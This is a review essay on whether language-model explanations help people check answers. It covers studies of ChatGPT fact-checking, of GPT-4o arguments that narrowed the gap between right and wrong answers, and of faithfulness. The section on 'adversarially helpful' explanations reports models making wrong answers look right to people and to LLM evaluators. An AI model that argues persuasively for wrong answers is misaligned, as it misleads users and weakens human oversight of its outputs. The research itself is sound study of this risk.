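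Most explanations don't let people verify the model's answer. A valid path through a maze proves that the maze can be solved, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. A path to one of three exits also doesn't show which exit is nearest. A passage from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm verifies that answer, but highlighting the enthusiastic phrases in a film review doesn't establish that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. At the time of the decision, nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

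Fok and Weld think people can rarely catch a model's mistakes by noticing bad reasons, because models often make mistakes for reasons that sound credible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the person may reject a correct answer. Anyone who rejects the model's answer still has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations enabled verification in five, the only five in which they credit explanations with complementary performance. The match is striking, but the table illustrates the theory more than it tests it, partly because they classified the tasks after the results were published. Their classification of one of the five, the trivia game Quiz Bowl, also conflicts with an earlier one. Bansal and colleagues, who included both Fok and Weld, had listed it among the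 tasks without complementary performance because the model outperformed top players.

Two of the studies in these reviews concern medicine. Fok and Weld list one on treating sepsis, in which explanations did not lead people and the model together to perform better than either alone. Bansal and colleagues list one on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, in which ROC-AUC was 0.66 for people alone, 0.78 for people with the model and its explanations, and 0.81 for the model alone. Both studies explained predictions by showing which features mattered, so we can infer little from them about how a doctor would respond to a persuasive paragraph.

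### Checking facts with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations written by ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. Eighty online workers judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and worded them to fool readers. For each claim, ChatGPT received ten Wikipedia passages and wrote a short paragraph saying whether the claim was true and why. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

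Each worker judged 20 claims in one of five conditions. The table shows their accuracy separately for claims ChatGPT judged correctly and claims it judged incorrectly, including in the conditions where workers did not see ChatGPT's verdict.

| What workers saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | – |
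| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | – |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, workers were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They spent a minute and a half less per claim with the explanation than with the passages. But compared with no help, the explanation raised accuracy by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was wrong.

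Workers who scored low on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong weren't necessarily careless. Fok and Weld argue that people should rely on a model when they can expect it to outperform them, even though they will then share its mistakes. Workers would have scored 78% by accepting every verdict, more than they scored with the explanations. But the explanations didn't help much in finding the mistakes. Workers who read them accepted 87% of the right verdicts and 65% of the wrong ones. Those who read only the passages reached the same conclusion as ChatGPT on 79% of the claims it got right and 46% of those it got wrong, so the passages were better for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

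Workers who rejected a wrong verdict most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can notice this mistake without knowing anything about Hughes. This fits Fok and Weld's argument. It also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined case, in which random heat maps helped people because they looked better when the model was right.

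The experiment had only 16 workers per condition, and none of them saw a verdict without an explanation, so the explanations may have persuaded people, or the verdicts alone might have been enough. A model from 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes on such claims. If it were right about 95% of them and people responded as they did in 2023, people would score about 84%, well below the model alone. They might trust a better model more, but then they would catch fewer of its remaining mistakes.

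### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Language models can also argue for a wrong answer on request. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues found that such explanations could make wrong answers look right, both to people and to language models acting as evaluators. They call this "adversarial helpfulness". The explanations often reframed the question or presented only the details that favoured the wrong answer.

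Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how much such arguments change people's judgement. They used 50 questions about social situations and 50 about general common sense, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. Online workers then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings, and the gap is the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers.

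| Argument shown with the answer | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers, making them harder to tell apart. Arguments in favour of an answer made it seem more plausible if it was wrong and, surprisingly, less plausible if it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.

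The arguments didn't contain new evidence about the situation. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this by pointing out that people in many households share a bedroom, but nothing in the question suggested that this person did. Workers needed no special knowledge to see this, yet such arguments lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point on average.

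The workers rated single answers rather than making decisions, and they still rated right answers higher than wrong ones on average. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the groups of workers could explain part of the change. Those differences are unlikely to explain why the same wrong answers about social situations scored 2.81 with an argument in favour and 1.85 with an argument against, because both ratings came from the new study.

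Herrewijnen and colleagues cite these findings and Fan, Zhang and Yuan's *When AI Persuades* (2026) as evidence that people often find a model's self-explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong. They warn that this may make mistakes harder to detect. In Palta and colleagues' study, however, the researchers told GPT-4o what to argue for, so it was not explaining its own answers. In the fact-checking experiment, ChatGPT's mistakes were its own, and workers accepted about two thirds of them.

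### Explanations as arguments to examine

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate critically, not as reports of how the model reached its answer. The explanations would be useful because they draw attention to assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives. Developers could even prevent a model from giving a final answer. In medicine, for example, the model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

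The proposal does not claim that the text is faithful, which nobody can currently guarantee. But it is in some tension with the same paper's view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, because an argument can be sound without being faithful. The more practical difficulty is that people may not be able to evaluate the arguments well enough.

Si and colleagues came close to testing this in a condition where people saw arguments both for and against each claim. Compared with a single explanation, seeing both arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Since the verdict was right for 78% of the claims, this implies an overall accuracy of about 69%, slightly below the 73% for people who only read the passages.

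One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for games won. ChatGPT repeated that he ranks third when arguing for the claim, and wrote that he ranks fifth when arguing against it. A reader who doesn't know the rankings can't tell from these texts which is right. Workers most often chose the side that seemed more convincing. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both texts supported the same verdict. This happened when ChatGPT failed to argue for the other side. A more capable model would probably argue well for either side, so readers would lose that clue.

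Bansal and colleagues' workers were also not significantly more accurate when they saw arguments for two answers instead of one. In Palta and colleagues' study, people rated right and wrong answers more similarly when they saw both sides than when they saw neither. Presenting both sides can therefore stop people from accepting one side too readily without making them better at choosing between the two.

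The proposal might work better for experts. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may recognise flawed reasoning or invented facts in an explanation that convinces a layperson. Alufaisan, Bansal, Si, Palta and their colleagues all recruited online workers, so their results don't show whether the proposal works better for experts. Herrewijnen and colleagues did not run an experiment, but they call for studies that compare people's accuracy, time and workload with and without explanations.

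Such a system would probably also need to provide sources that readers can check, but people may not use them well. People's accuracy on the questions ChatGPT got wrong was 35% with its explanation alone and 43% with the passages added, which was not a significant difference. They also took longer with both than with the passages alone.

### What faithfulness would add

If someone can check an argument completely, its faithfulness to the model's reasoning doesn't help them decide whether to accept the model's answer. A path through a maze is still valid if the model solved the maze by some other method and drew the path afterwards. Fok and Weld make this point about single decisions, but accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a model can and cannot do, which is useful when they can't check the argument for a later answer.

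Someone who can't check the argument has to decide how far to trust the model. If the explanation is only a justification, it may sound equally good whether the model is right or wrong. A faithful explanation could reveal a reason not to trust the answer. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a medical model that had learned to predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Doctors can't check in advance whether a patient will survive, but an explanation of what the model had learned helped medical experts suspect that the model was wrong.

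Suppose such a model is right for 80% of patients overall, but for only 40% of those with asthma, who make up a tenth of the total. It is then right for about 84.4% of the others. A doctor who is right 70% of the time would do best to decide alone when the model relied on asthma and accept its answer otherwise. Accuracy would rise from 80% to about 83% (0.9 × 0.844 + 0.1 × 0.7). If the explanations cited age and blood pressure instead, the doctor would have no reason to treat patients with asthma differently.

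The gain depends on the doctor recognising that the reason is bad and making a better decision without the model. Faithfulness doesn't help with either, or when the model makes a mistake for a reason the doctor would also have found convincing. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help other models predict a model's answers, but this doesn't show whether explanations would help the doctor, who already has the model's answer and needs to know whether it is right.
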